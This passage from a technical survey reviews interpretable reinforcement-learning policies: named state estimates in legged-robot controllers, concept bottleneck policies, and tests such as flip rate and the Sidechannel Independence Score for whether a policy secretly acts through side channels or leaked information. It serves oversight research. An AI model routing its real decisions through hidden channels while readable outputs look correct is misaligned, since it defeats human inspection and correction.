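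More recent results depend on which quantities designers name and which they leave to the latent vector. *RAIWAY* (2026) tested a two-legged robot on large wheels with an explicit estimator, with a latent vector trained to capture contact with the ground, and with both. The robot scored 39 percent for crossing rocky ground with the estimator alone and 83 percent with the latent vector alone. With both, it climbed the test step every time and got furthest over the rocks.

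*Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) reports a case where a readable feature hurt performance. It compared a hand-designed measure of foot slip with a learned code for slip as inputs to a state estimator. On soft ground, which was absent from training, the error in estimated rotation was 4.24 with the hand-designed measure, 3.76 with raw foot velocity, and 1.48 with the learned code.

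Designers still use explicit estimators when they know which quantities they need. *Beyond Robustness* (2025) estimates a moving load so that the robot can steady it. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses an estimator like Ji's for robots with broken motors, because their unusual foot contact patterns violate the assumptions of conventional methods. Designers can also use named quantities only as training targets, as in *SleepWalking* (2026), which trains one shared latent vector to reconstruct the robot's state and the terrain.

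### State variables that a planner can limit

A named estimate can improve the policy's score and also help enforce limits on behavior. Suppose an engineer wants a robot never to bend its knee past a certain angle. Reward can discourage this, but if a planner's predictions include the knee angle, it can reject any action predicted to break the limit.

Shirwatkar, Saxena and colleagues (2024) built such a planner for the Unitree Go1 in *PIP-Loco*. During training, the policy receives a velocity estimate and a learned model's predictions of the next few steps. With predictions five steps ahead, the average return was 9.69 when they consisted entirely of future sensor readings, 9.75 when a latent vector was added, and 8.13 when the predicted future was compressed into latent vectors. The Hybrid Internal Model scored 8.59.

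The gap between 9.69 and 9.75 is well within the variation between training runs, so the extra latent vector brought no clear benefit. It also didn't make the policy more robust to heavy sensor noise, where the version without it scored 8.16 and the version with it scored 7.99. In DreamWaQ, by contrast, adding a latent vector helped a great deal. The results may differ because the PIP-Loco policy without a latent vector also receives predicted readings, which may supply much of what a latent vector otherwise would.

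Shirwatkar and colleagues used the version without latent vectors for planning, partly because limits are harder to enforce in a latent space. The planner generates hundreds of action sequences, predicts where each would lead, discards those that break a limit, and uses the best remaining ones to improve its next set. In simulation, they commanded the robot to move forwards and sideways at 2 m/s at the same time, which could make it unstable. The planner adjusted the command, and the body tilted less than it did without planning.

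Adding a camera makes a fully named state much harder to specify, because nobody can list everything in an image that might matter to a walking robot. Shirwatkar, Gupta and Kolathaya (2026), in *VIP-Loco*, therefore divided the model's state into

y = [x, h, z]

where x contains the position, orientation and velocity of the body and the state of the joints, h is a memory of earlier steps, and z is a latent vector. Two squared-error terms in the loss tie x to its true values in the simulator, one for the current step and one for the next. Another term makes the whole state reconstruct the camera's depth image, which records the distance to each visible surface. To predict future values of x, the model uses standard equations for the motion of rigid bodies. The planner can then set limits on joint angles, joint speeds and the speed of the body, all of which appear in x.

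The published ablation compares VIP-Loco with and without planning. For the four-legged robot, planning raised the average return on five of six terrains. The largest gain, from 16.2 to 18.8, was on a narrow passage that the robot has to tilt to get through. On slopes, the return fell from 28.4 to 27.2. Most of these differences are smaller than the reported spread. For a two-legged robot, planning slightly lowered the return on gaps and in low crawl spaces.

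These numbers don't show how much the explicit state contributes, because every version of VIP-Loco includes x. They also measure return rather than how often each version exceeded a limit, and staying within limits is the main reason for having x. Shirwatkar and colleagues say that VIP-Loco's advantage over an earlier camera-based system without planning lies mainly in interpretability and constraints, since the two have similar success rates on several terrains. All the VIP-Loco experiments were in simulation, although PIP-Loco has run on a real robot.

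A limit on x applies only to the predicted x. If the limit on knee angle is 90 degrees and the model predicts 80 but the knee reaches 95, the planner will accept an action that it should have rejected. Because the model in PIP-Loco learns from the behaviour of the trained policy, its predictions may become unreliable when the planner chooses actions very different from the policy's.

### A force estimate that also steers

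Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, added another named quantity, the outside force on the robot's body. Their encoder reads ten observations covering 0.18 seconds and outputs three numbers for velocity, three for force in newtons and a latent vector of ten. The policy receives all 16 along with the current observation. The total loss is

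L = L(PPO) + 3 · L(estimates)

where L(estimates) is the squared error of the velocity and force outputs. PPO's loss also adjusts those outputs, because its gradients pass from the policy back into the encoder. In Ji's system, only the supervised loss trains the estimator. Wang's force output could therefore drift from the true force if that earned more reward, and only measurement can show how far it has drifted.

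The measured errors are fairly small. In simulation, the average error was between 1.4 and 2.8 newtons for forces of up to 50 newtons. On a real Go1 standing still, a 5-kilogram dumbbell weighing 49 newtons produced an estimate of 45.9 newtons. A sideways pull that a spring scale measured at 45 newtons produced an estimate of 50.1 newtons.

Because the output is a force, it also lets a person lead the robot on a leash. A short formula turns the estimated pull into a walking command. Pulls of 10 newtons or less have no effect. For stronger pulls, the commanded speed is 0.05 m/s times the whole force in newtons, so a 20-newton forward pull commands a speed of 1 m/s. The angle of the pull sets how fast the robot turns.

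An engineer can work out what an estimation error would do to these commands. Wang and colleagues prove that, for forward pulls of at least 22 newtons, a force estimate that is wrong by at most 2 newtons makes the commanded speed wrong by at most

0.05 × 2 = 0.1 m/s

and the turning command wrong by at most 0.5 radians per second. Near the 10-newton threshold, the same error can do more harm: if the robot estimates a 9-newton pull as 11, it receives a command of 0.55 m/s when it should receive none. The estimate can also be wrong by more than 2 newtons, as it was by 5.1 for the sideways pull on the real robot. For a pull well above the threshold, an error that large could make the commanded speed wrong by about 0.26 m/s.

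The system also resisted steady pushes better than the policies it was compared with. Across three simulated tests, 94.6 percent of robots stayed up for 30 seconds, compared with 68.3 percent for a policy that received only the current observation. A policy with a latent vector trained on the same kind of history averaged 68.7 percent. That policy lacked both a velocity estimate and a force estimate, though. Each result also comes from a single trained policy. Wang and colleagues leave measuring each part's contribution to future work, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the force estimate.

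### What engineers can check and what stays in the latent vector

Ji and colleagues argued in 2022 that other modules cannot use a latent vector because nobody can interpret its numbers. The planners and the leash controller, for example, each need an input with a known meaning. People can also detect errors in a named estimate. Ji's estimator had an average forward-velocity error of 0.024 m/s in simulation but 0.107 m/s on the real robot on normal ground, where a conventional estimator running at the same time had an error of 0.078 m/s. On a slippery plate, the errors were 0.121 m/s for Ji's estimator and 0.053 m/s for the conventional one.

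Even so, the policy using the learned estimator followed commands more accurately than a separate policy using the conventional one. Ji and colleagues suppose that the policy's other inputs, such as recent joint history, make up for errors in the estimate. If so, correcting the velocity estimate might change the robot's behaviour less than an engineer expects.

The ablations can't show how much a trained policy relies on its named inputs. Ji and colleagues removed an estimate and then trained a new policy, which measures how much the estimate helps learning. To test whether the finished policy uses the estimate, researchers would have to intervene on it while the robot walks. In the hybrid designs, z might also encode velocity, since nothing in their losses prevents this, and the policy could then get velocity from z.

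Much of what these policies respond to remains in z. In the Hybrid Internal Model, only three of the encoder's 19 outputs have names, and in Wang's system six of 16 do. Even named outputs can omit the information an engineer most wants. Wang's estimator gives the size and direction of a force, but not whether a load or a person is causing it. In VIP-Loco, x describes the robot's own body, and information about nearby walls has to come from the camera through h and z. The planner can cap the robot's speed in a narrow passage, but it cannot set a minimum distance to the wall because x does not include that distance.

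## Can a policy be made to act only through human-readable concepts?

The hybrid walking controllers could always fall back on their latent vector. A concept bottleneck takes it away, so the policy becomes

π(s) = f(g(s))

where s is what the agent observes, g predicts a list of human-readable features, which researchers in this area call concepts, and f chooses the action from those predictions alone. In Pong, g might turn the screen into the ball's height, its velocity and its distance from the paddle, and f would never receive a pixel. If the paddle then moves the wrong way, an engineer can check whether g misread the screen or f responded badly to a correct reading. The engineer can also overwrite a wrong value, and f will act on the new one.

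f is usually still a neural network, so, as in KataGo, readable inputs do not make the calculation itself easy to follow. For Pong, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each.

### Learning from reward and from labels

The design comes from image classification, where a network might estimate the spacing of a knee joint and the presence of bone spurs before grading a patient's arthritis. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, adapted it to teams of agents, in work first shown at a workshop in 2022. The training loss is

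L = L_RL + λ · L_C

L_RL is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO, and lowering it makes the policy earn more reward. L_C adds up the errors in the predicted concepts, using squared error for a quantity such as a position and log loss for a yes-or-no concept such as "the door is open". The weight λ sets how much L_C counts. With λ = 0, g is an ordinary encoder because nothing trains its outputs to match the concepts they are named after.

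When researchers train f and g together, both terms adjust g. Reward can then move a predicted concept away from its true value, as it could with the force estimate in Wang's walking controller. A larger λ reduces this effect. Raman and colleagues avoid the conflict by training g on labels first, then f on reward. Even then, a predicted value can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as leakage.

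Grupen trained ten such policies with λ = 0.1 in a cooking game where two agents fetch tomatoes, cook them and deliver soup. The bottleneck policies played about as well as ordinary ones. They also allowed a new kind of test, in which Grupen replaced everything an agent believed about its teammate with a fixed value and measured the change in the team's reward. The reward collapsed for a pair in which one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other handled the dishes. It did not fall for another pair, whose agents cooked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen.

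Replacing an agent's concepts about itself with a fixed value tested whether the agent was lazy. If the team does just as well with an agent incapacitated in this way, that agent was contributing nothing. If reward drops, the cause might be an unfamiliar input as well as missing information, because the fixed value may not have appeared in training. Grupen acknowledges this possibility and proposes ways to test for it.

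### Correcting robots that play tag

The other early version is the concept policy model. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of robots to defend a goal by tagging attackers before they reached it. The concepts were the distance and direction of each attacker, whether an attacker was close enough to tag, which one to pursue, and which of three strategies the attackers were following. The robots' observations already consisted of positions, velocities and orientations, so g did not have to interpret images.

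Zabounidis and colleagues compared a strict bottleneck with a network that had no concept layer. They also measured how often the bottleneck policy won when a program replaced every wrong concept value with the right one:

| Game | No concepts | Concept bottleneck | Bottleneck, values corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% |
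| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 95% |

Policies with the bottleneck won far more often in simulation than those without it, although a network without one could in principle learn the same behaviour. Like KataGo's ownership targets, the labels helped the network learn which information to extract from its input, which it would learn slowly from a sparse win-or-lose signal. The comparison therefore measures the value of extra supervision as well as the effect of the bottleneck, and it includes only two training runs per design.

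On real robots, g no longer predicted the concepts accurately. The root-mean-square error in an opponent's direction rose from about 18 degrees to about 107. Correcting the concepts raised the win rate from 25 to 95 percent, so f still chose good actions when given the right values. The network without concepts could not be corrected this way. It won 35 percent of its games on real robots by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did.

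When only some of the concepts were corrected, correcting more of them did not always raise the win rate. The real robots won 80 percent of games with direction and distance corrected, but 60 percent with tagging range and choice of target corrected as well. Zabounidis and colleagues found that these additional corrections made the predicted strategy less accurate, which may have hurt the defenders. But the main results on real robots come from 20 games each, and if these do too, the difference is only 16 wins against 12.

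They also set concepts to chosen values and watched what the agents did. When they set the defenders' concepts to indicate that the attackers were moving left, the defenders went left to intercept them. When they set an agent's concepts to indicate that an opponent was in range, the agent became much more likely to tag. These interventions show that the policy uses the concepts, and roughly as their names suggest.

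### Labelling frames that the agent has not reached yet

Computing L_C requires the true value of every concept. In a simulator, code can read these values from memory, but somebody has to supply them for images from a real car's camera. Joint training requires labels for every frame the agent visits, which came to between 1 and 15 million labels in the five environments that *LICORICE* examined. People who provide that many labels get tired and make mistakes, and using a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) instead could be very expensive.

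Labelling one small batch of frames at the start takes less work, but the frames an agent sees change as it improves. DoorKey is a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. An untrained agent seldom opens the door, so early frames rarely show it open. If g learns only from those frames, it will be least reliable in the situations a competent agent meets later.

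*LICORICE*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, spreads a fixed budget of labels over several rounds of training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm collects frames from its games.
2. The algorithm discards many of them, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a second label on almost the same picture teaches g very little.
3. Several copies of the concept predictor, called an ensemble, guess the concepts in the remaining frames. The algorithm requests labels for the frames on which the copies disagree most.
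4. The algorithm trains g on all the labels so far, then trains f on reward while g stays fixed.

As the policy improves, it reaches new situations that supply frames for the next round. In DoorKey, the open door starts to appear in the data once the agent has learned to use the key. The ensemble helps because copies trained on the same labels tend to make matching predictions on familiar frames and different ones on unfamiliar frames, but it can miss a mistake that all the copies make.

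The five environments were an image-based pole-balancing task, a grid world with moving obstacles, DoorKey, and the Atari games Pong and Boxing. The budget was 300 to 500 labels in the first three and at most 5,000 in the two Atari games. Reward was close to the maximum in all five. Joint training used at least 200 times as many labels as the largest of these budgets.

A policy might earn high reward with inaccurate concepts, since f could learn to work around errors in g. *LICORICE* also reports concept error, the gap between predicted and true concept values. This error was generally lower than when the same budget was used on randomly chosen frames or on frames from the start of training. Removing the repeated rounds, the thinning of frames and the ensemble one at a time showed that each was needed for the best combination of reward and concept error across the five environments. The repeated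 rounds most directly address the way frames change as the policy learns. In pole balancing, for example, an untrained policy drops the pole within moments, so it produces few frames of a pole that has been held steady for long.

To test correction at run time, the experimenters corrupted the concept values that f received, then restored the true values one concept at a time. Reward recovered as they corrected more concepts. In a DoorKey example, changing only the value of "door open" made the agent choose a different action. The experimenters added these errors themselves, whereas the real tag robots' errors came from g. The test shows that f responds to corrected values, but not how often a person watching the agent would notice a wrong one.

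Raman and colleagues tested the effect of correcting g's own errors. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, correcting a random half of the concepts raised reward by 7 percent, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30 percent. The corrections came from the simulator and were always right, whereas a human supervisor would sometimes be wrong.

### Letting a vision-language model write the labels

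Labelling with a vision-language model becomes affordable when only a few thousand frames need labels, but the labels may not be accurate enough. *LICORICE* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as the labeller. Policies trained with its labels reached 83 and 88 percent of the maximum reward in the two grid worlds, but less than 25 percent in pole balancing, Pong and Boxing. The grid worlds have a few clearly drawn objects in distinct cells, whereas the other three tasks require fairly exact positions and speeds. In pole balancing, a small error in the pole's angle can make the policy push the wrong way.

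GPT-4o is now several generations old, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model. The closest recent work is *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026), which tests vision-language models that play Atari games themselves. The model lists the objects in a frame with their coordinates and then chooses an action. The paper compares this with giving the model exact coordinates from the console's memory, which separates mistakes in reading the screen from mistakes in play. The coordinates that the model extracts can either help or hurt its play.

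*AtariBench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 30-second runs. Trained PPO agents were publicly available for 16 games and ranked first on 14 of them. These rankings are a poor guide to labelling ability because a model might locate the ball correctly and still choose a bad move, and a labeller for *LICORICE* never has to choose moves.

Another option is to label recorded data. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, put a concept bottleneck in a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. On LIBERO-90, a collection of robot manipulation tasks, the model averaged 91.9 percent accuracy in identifying concepts such as whether a bowl was present or whether an object was in the robot's grasp. Because the recordings exist before training, labellers can label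 them once, but the robot may later reach situations that the recordings do not contain.

A policy can also learn from concept labels without depending on them to act. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to derive concepts about objects from a written description of the task. The policy learns to reconstruct these concepts as a second task, and it receives an additional reward, based on the accuracy of its reconstructions, that directs its exploration towards relevant objects. The method tolerated labelling errors in simulation and succeeded in 80 percent of attempts at a task with a real robot arm. A wrong label does less damage here because f does not act on it directly, but this also means the design lacks the bottleneck's guarantee that every action depends on named concepts.

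### Who lists the concepts?

The main objection to a concept bottleneck is that someone has to know, before training, which concepts are sufficient. As with hand-designed Go features, f treats situations with the same concept values identically, even when they need different actions. In the two-against-two tag game, leaving out the direction and distance of opponents cut the win rate from 83 to 23 percent. Zabounidis and colleagues raised it to 51 percent by adding a side channel, a latent vector that bypasses the concepts, but the results then varied greatly between training runs.

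*What's in the Bottle* (2026), a survey of concept bottleneck models, lists defining and obtaining concepts among the approach's main challenges. Some designs, such as SCoBots (2024), build their concepts from objects in the game, but a person still decides which object properties to include.

Raman and colleagues partly automate the choice of concepts. From a large bank of candidates, their method picks a small set that separates situations requiring different decisions. Suppose an agent moves around a ring of four squares numbered 1 to 4, earning 1 point for each step it spends on squares 1 or 3 and nothing on the others. It knows only the answer to one yes-or-no question about its square's number. If the question is "Is the number even?", it can stay on odd squares and leave even ones, for an average return of 9.5. If the question is "Is the number divisible by 3?", it can't tell squares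 1, 2 and 4 apart. It has to keep moving on all three, so it leaves square 1 when it should stay, and its average return falls to 9.1.

In general, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following an already trained policy. The distance between two states is the largest difference in this return over all actions:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

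Let ε be the largest distance between any two states that share the same concept values. If Q belongs to the best possible policy, then the return lost by acting on the concepts alone is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

If ε is zero, the concepts lose no information that matters to the decision. Otherwise the limit is loose, at 20,000 times ε for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

The selection algorithm looks for at most k concepts that minimize the total distance between states they fail to separate. Where a solution exists, the concepts must also separate at least 75 percent of the pairs of states in which the trained policy acts differently. Raman and colleagues prove that one version of the algorithm finds the set with the smallest possible ε. But the proof depends on a constraint that they later dropped because the policies performed better without it, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they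 tested.

They limited the selection to a quarter of the candidate concepts in each of five environments and compared the method with random choice and two simpler rules. With exact concept values, the method beat the best alternative by 159 percent in CartPole, 44 percent in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28 percent in a grid world and 5 percent in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When g predicted the values from images, the method was among the best in Pong too. In the grid world, it consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the two simpler rules missed.

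Selecting concepts well can't make up for having too few of them or a weak predictor. In CartPole, no policy with two concepts scored above 38 out of 100, and none scored above 43 when the predictor g was 85 percent accurate. With three concepts and 95 percent accuracy, a policy could score 77.

Raman and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm could reproduce a human choice of concepts. Earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 concepts by hand for a standard set of bird photographs, and the algorithm picked the same 112. A simple rule that keeps the concepts that divide the photographs most evenly also picked them, so this test gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate algorithm.

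The method still requires a bank of candidate concepts, and the algorithm can select only from that bank. For Pong, the 228 candidates were thresholds on quantities that the experimenters had listed, such as the ball's velocity or its offset from the paddle. Raman and colleagues note that a language model could write the bank. The method also needs a policy trained without concepts to estimate Q, although a partly trained one was enough in the grid world.

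In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) uses neither a bank nor labels. The method sorts the latent vectors from a trained agent's encoder into 64 clusters, then trains a new policy that receives only the current cluster's number. On a 7-by-7 Go board, the new policy won 99.1 percent of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5 percent for the original agent. Assigning a position to a different cluster changed the chosen move in 69.4 percent of trials, so the clusters affect what the agent does. When Pravetz replaced the policy's moves with random ones in one especially important cluster, which covered 15.4 percent of positions, the policy's win rate fell from 100 to 51.8 percent.

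The win rates are less impressive than they look, because in another of Pravetz's experiments a policy that gave the same output for every position beat GnuGo 97.2 percent of the time. On the Atari game Breakout, where positions and speeds vary almost continuously, the same method did no better than random play. The clusters also changed considerably when Pravetz repeated the sorting from a different random start. Each cluster is identified only by a number, so to turn it into a human-readable concept, a person would have to look through its positions and work out what they have in common, which may be nothing a Go player would recognise.

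## How can one tell whether a policy uses the readable concepts or goes around them?

A policy can predict every concept correctly and still base its actions on something else. Suppose a simplified Pong agent has a single concept, c, which is +1 when the ball is above the paddle and −1 when it is below. The encoder outputs a readable value ĉ, which training has matched to c, and an unlabelled number z, which happens to be another copy of c. The paddle moves up if the following sum is positive and down if it is negative:

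0.1 · ĉ + 0.9 · z

When the ball is above the paddle, both numbers are +1, the sum is 1.0 and the paddle moves up. Every concept value and every action is correct. But if an engineer overwrites ĉ with −1, the sum is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and the paddle still moves up. Corrections fail for the same reason. If the encoder misreads the screen and outputs −1 for both numbers, restoring ĉ to +1 gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the paddle still moves away from the ball.

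### Side channels and leakage

The number z is a side channel. Policies with a side channel have the form

a = f(ĉ, ψ(s))

where ĉ = g(s) holds the predicted concepts and ψ(s) is a latent vector that nobody has labelled. The hybrid walking controllers have this form too. A side channel is easy to find because it is part of the network's design. Leakage needs no extra path, because the additional information travels inside the concept values. Most concept predictors output a soft value, such as a probability of 0.97 that a door is open. Both 0.97 and 0.91 mean "open", but f can respond to the difference, and training may have used that difference to encode whether the agent holds the key.

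*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this, using points on a plane in four clusters centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters. The label alternates from one cluster to the next (0, 1, 0, 1), so knowing only whether the concept is true doesn't help predict it. But the soft concept value rises with height. If it followed the standard logistic curve, the cluster centres would get values of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, which are different enough to tell the clusters apart. A simple classifier predicted the label with 85.6 percent accuracy from the soft values, but only 49.5 percent when they were rounded to 0 or 1.

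The same thing happened with handwritten digits. The concepts were "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and the data contained no 3s or 4s, yet the concepts' soft values still helped a classifier tell odd digits from even ones.

Rounding has a cost, because a soft value can also express real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues made another set of points in which two clusters overlap, so that doubt about the concept is a legitimate clue to the label. To keep this clue without the leakage, they ran the concept predictor repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each output and averaged the results:

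| Data | Soft values | Rounded values | Average of rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate clusters | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even digits, without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Overlapping clusters | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

Lockhart and colleagues conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that rounded values can leak too, though less. Rounded values still contain the predictor's mistakes, and f may be able to use a pattern in those mistakes.

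Weak supervision of the concepts makes leakage worse. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a label that was true if either of two concepts was true. When the weight λ on the concept loss was only 0.01, the predicted values for one concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept. Lowering λ in a concept bottleneck policy to get more reward may therefore also increase leakage.

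### What each test can detect

The most direct test changes the concepts, leaves the side channel alone and counts how often the action changes:

flip rate = share of situations in which f(ĉ′, z) ≠ f(ĉ, z)

Here ĉ′ is the altered value. For a yes-or-no concept, the experimenter reverses the value. For a quantity such as ball height, the experimenter can shuffle the values across frames. Shuffling keeps each value realistic but can produce impossible combinations, such as a listed height below the paddle for a ball that is above it.

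The Pong agent's flip rate is zero because the concept never decides the action. A flip rate can also be zero because concepts overlap. If a list includes both the ball's height and its height relative to the paddle, changing one may have no effect because f can still use the other. Flipping related concepts together helps to rule this out. Recording the score behind each action also helps. The Pong agent's score falls from 1.0 to 0.8 after a flip, so the concept has some influence, but never enough to change the action.

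Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a test that changes the side channel instead. They replace z with a fixed value z̄, such as its average over the training data, and count how often the output stays the same. They call the result the Sidechannel Independence Score:

SIS = share of inputs for which f(ĉ, z̄) = f(ĉ, z)

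With 1,000 independent test inputs, the paper's statistical bound puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured score, at 95 percent confidence. The paper's example gives a margin of 2 points, which is narrower than the bound allows.

If the ball is above and below the paddle equally often, the average of z in the Pong example is 0. Replacing z with this average reduces the sum to 0.1 · ĉ, which always has the right sign, so SIS is 1, the best possible score. Yet flipping the concept in the original policy changes no actions. The results differ because SIS measures whether the concepts would be enough without the side channel, while the flip rate measures whether they affect the action when it is present. Flipping z and leaving ĉ alone reverses every action, which confirms that z determines the action. The engineer can easily fix this by permanently setting z to 0.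 The agent then plays exactly as before, but overwriting ĉ now moves the paddle.

Information theory provides a measure of leakage. Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the correct label and H, the entropy, is the uncertainty about y that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. For the four separate clusters, the true concept leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the label. If the soft value removed all of it, the leakage would be one bit. To estimate the two entropies, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ together, then compare their errors. In synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimate usually rose and fell as it should. It also depended on the type of classifier, and it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

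One can apply the same formula to a side channel by replacing ĉ with z. For the Pong agent, the result is zero because c already determines the right action, so z adds nothing. Such measures detect additional information, but they miss a policy that bypasses its readable concepts by using an unreadable copy of them. Debot and Marra make this objection to an earlier information-based score.

### What it costs to rely less on the side channel

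To reduce this reliance, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) randomly switches off the whole side channel during training, so that f has to learn to work without it some of the time. Debot and Marra instead add a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. In their tests, the penalty increased independence more than random switching did.

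The penalty can reduce accuracy very little. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as grey hair, the most accurate linear model scored 84.94 percent without the penalty and 84.75 percent with it. The largest weights in the penalised model belonged to named attributes, whereas many of the largest in the other model belonged to unnamed numbers. The 0.19-point loss is probably near the low end, because it comes from comparing the most accurate model of each kind. A stronger penalty could give more independence but reduce accuracy further.

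How much accuracy a model loses by avoiding the side channel also depends on f. In another task, the network had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts identified both digits, so they contained all the information it needed. Models with a neural network as f still used the side channel heavily when trained only for accuracy. When trained with the penalty, they reached high accuracy without using the side channel. Models with a linear f could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

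Debot and Marra explain this with a smaller case, in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear model has to get the missing combinations from the side channel. Simplifying f to make it readable can therefore make the policy more dependent on the uninterpretable numbers in the side channel.

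### Is leakage always a defect?

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage makes a model's explanations misleading. In their example, a system recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the system may learn to encode information about spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who reads that value then misses part of the reason for the recommendation, and correcting it may change the treatment for reasons unrelated to grade. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise holds that leakage makes models harder to interpret and correct.

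Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model without leakage is then too inaccurate to be useful. In the main experiment, models identified 200 bird species from photographs with only 22 of the 112 available concepts. A strict model was 47.61 percent accurate, compared with 73.31 percent for one with a side channel of 500 numbers. The two predicted the concepts about equally well.

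The side-channel model also responded well to corrections, which it had not done under ordinary training. Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss term that measures the error in the final answer after every concept has been set to its true value. This trains f to combine correct concepts with the side channel's output. The resulting model and the strict model shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a side-channel model without the extra term shared 2.01 with the strict one.

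The accuracy argument is convincing for this task, but the comparison of weights is less convincing. Five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and a weight's effect also depends on the size of the number it multiplies. Most of the 25.7-point gain presumably comes from information outside the 22 concepts, so a list of the most important concepts would omit the information that changed the result for many of those birds.

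Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. That is true if the explanation must show which species the bird belongs to. But if the strict model uses rounded concepts without leakage, their values fully explain why the model gave its answer, even a wrong one. Someone checking what a controller can respond to needs this explanation of the model's answer.

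The defence covers only "benign" leakage. For leakage to be benign, the side channel must hold all the useful information missing from the concepts (sufficiency), and what a concept contributes to the answer must stay in the value that a person would overwrite (localisation). The Pong agent fails localisation because z repeats the concept.

Even benign leakage does not make corrections safe. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

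η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average error after the correction and R(∅) is the average error with no corrections. They prove that this harm can be as large as one likes even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The trouble is that f learns to use ĉ and z together, mistakes included. Correcting ĉ without changing z can give f a combination that it handles badly. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence had already conceded that good representations cannot guarantee useful corrections, since these also depend on f.

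Verghese and colleagues then tested the extra loss term on bird photographs, with 80 lists of 50 concepts. After all 50 corrections, the average error was slightly lower than before. But people seldom correct 50 concepts, and in 91.2 percent of the sampled correction sequences, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Another loss term, which penalises each correction that increases the error, reduced that share to 51.4 percent. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.21 to 78.11 percent.

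The percentages overstate the problem because they count even tiny increases. The largest increase in loss along the way averaged 0.0054, and the new term reduced this average to 0.0004. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the task required, which is when, according to the defence, leakage should be allowed.

Both sides have a case, but for different uses. An engineer who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections can reasonably keep a side channel, as long as the tests include partial corrections. A safety reviewer who needs to know that an action can depend only on the listed concepts has to reject the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

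### When a changed action changes the next state

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification, where changing the answer for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. In reinforcement learning, changing a policy's action changes the next observation, and therefore every later concept and side-channel value.

Small differences can therefore add up. Suppose a policy has an SIS of 98 percent, so that switching off the side channel changes 2 percent of its actions. If these changes were independent, the chance of getting through 200 steps without one would be

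0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 percent. After the first difference, the policy may also reach states that were absent from the data used to calculate the score. Debot and Marra tested only images, and nobody appears to have measured SIS on a reinforcement learning policy.

The number of changed actions is also a poor guide to the damage. A Pong paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame can usually recover, but one wrong push near the ground might crash a lunar lander. If a flip changes the action in state s from a to a′, and the policy then continues as usual, the expected loss of return is

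Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

where Q is the policy's expected return after each action. In a simulator, researchers can estimate this by saving the state and playing on from both actions many times.

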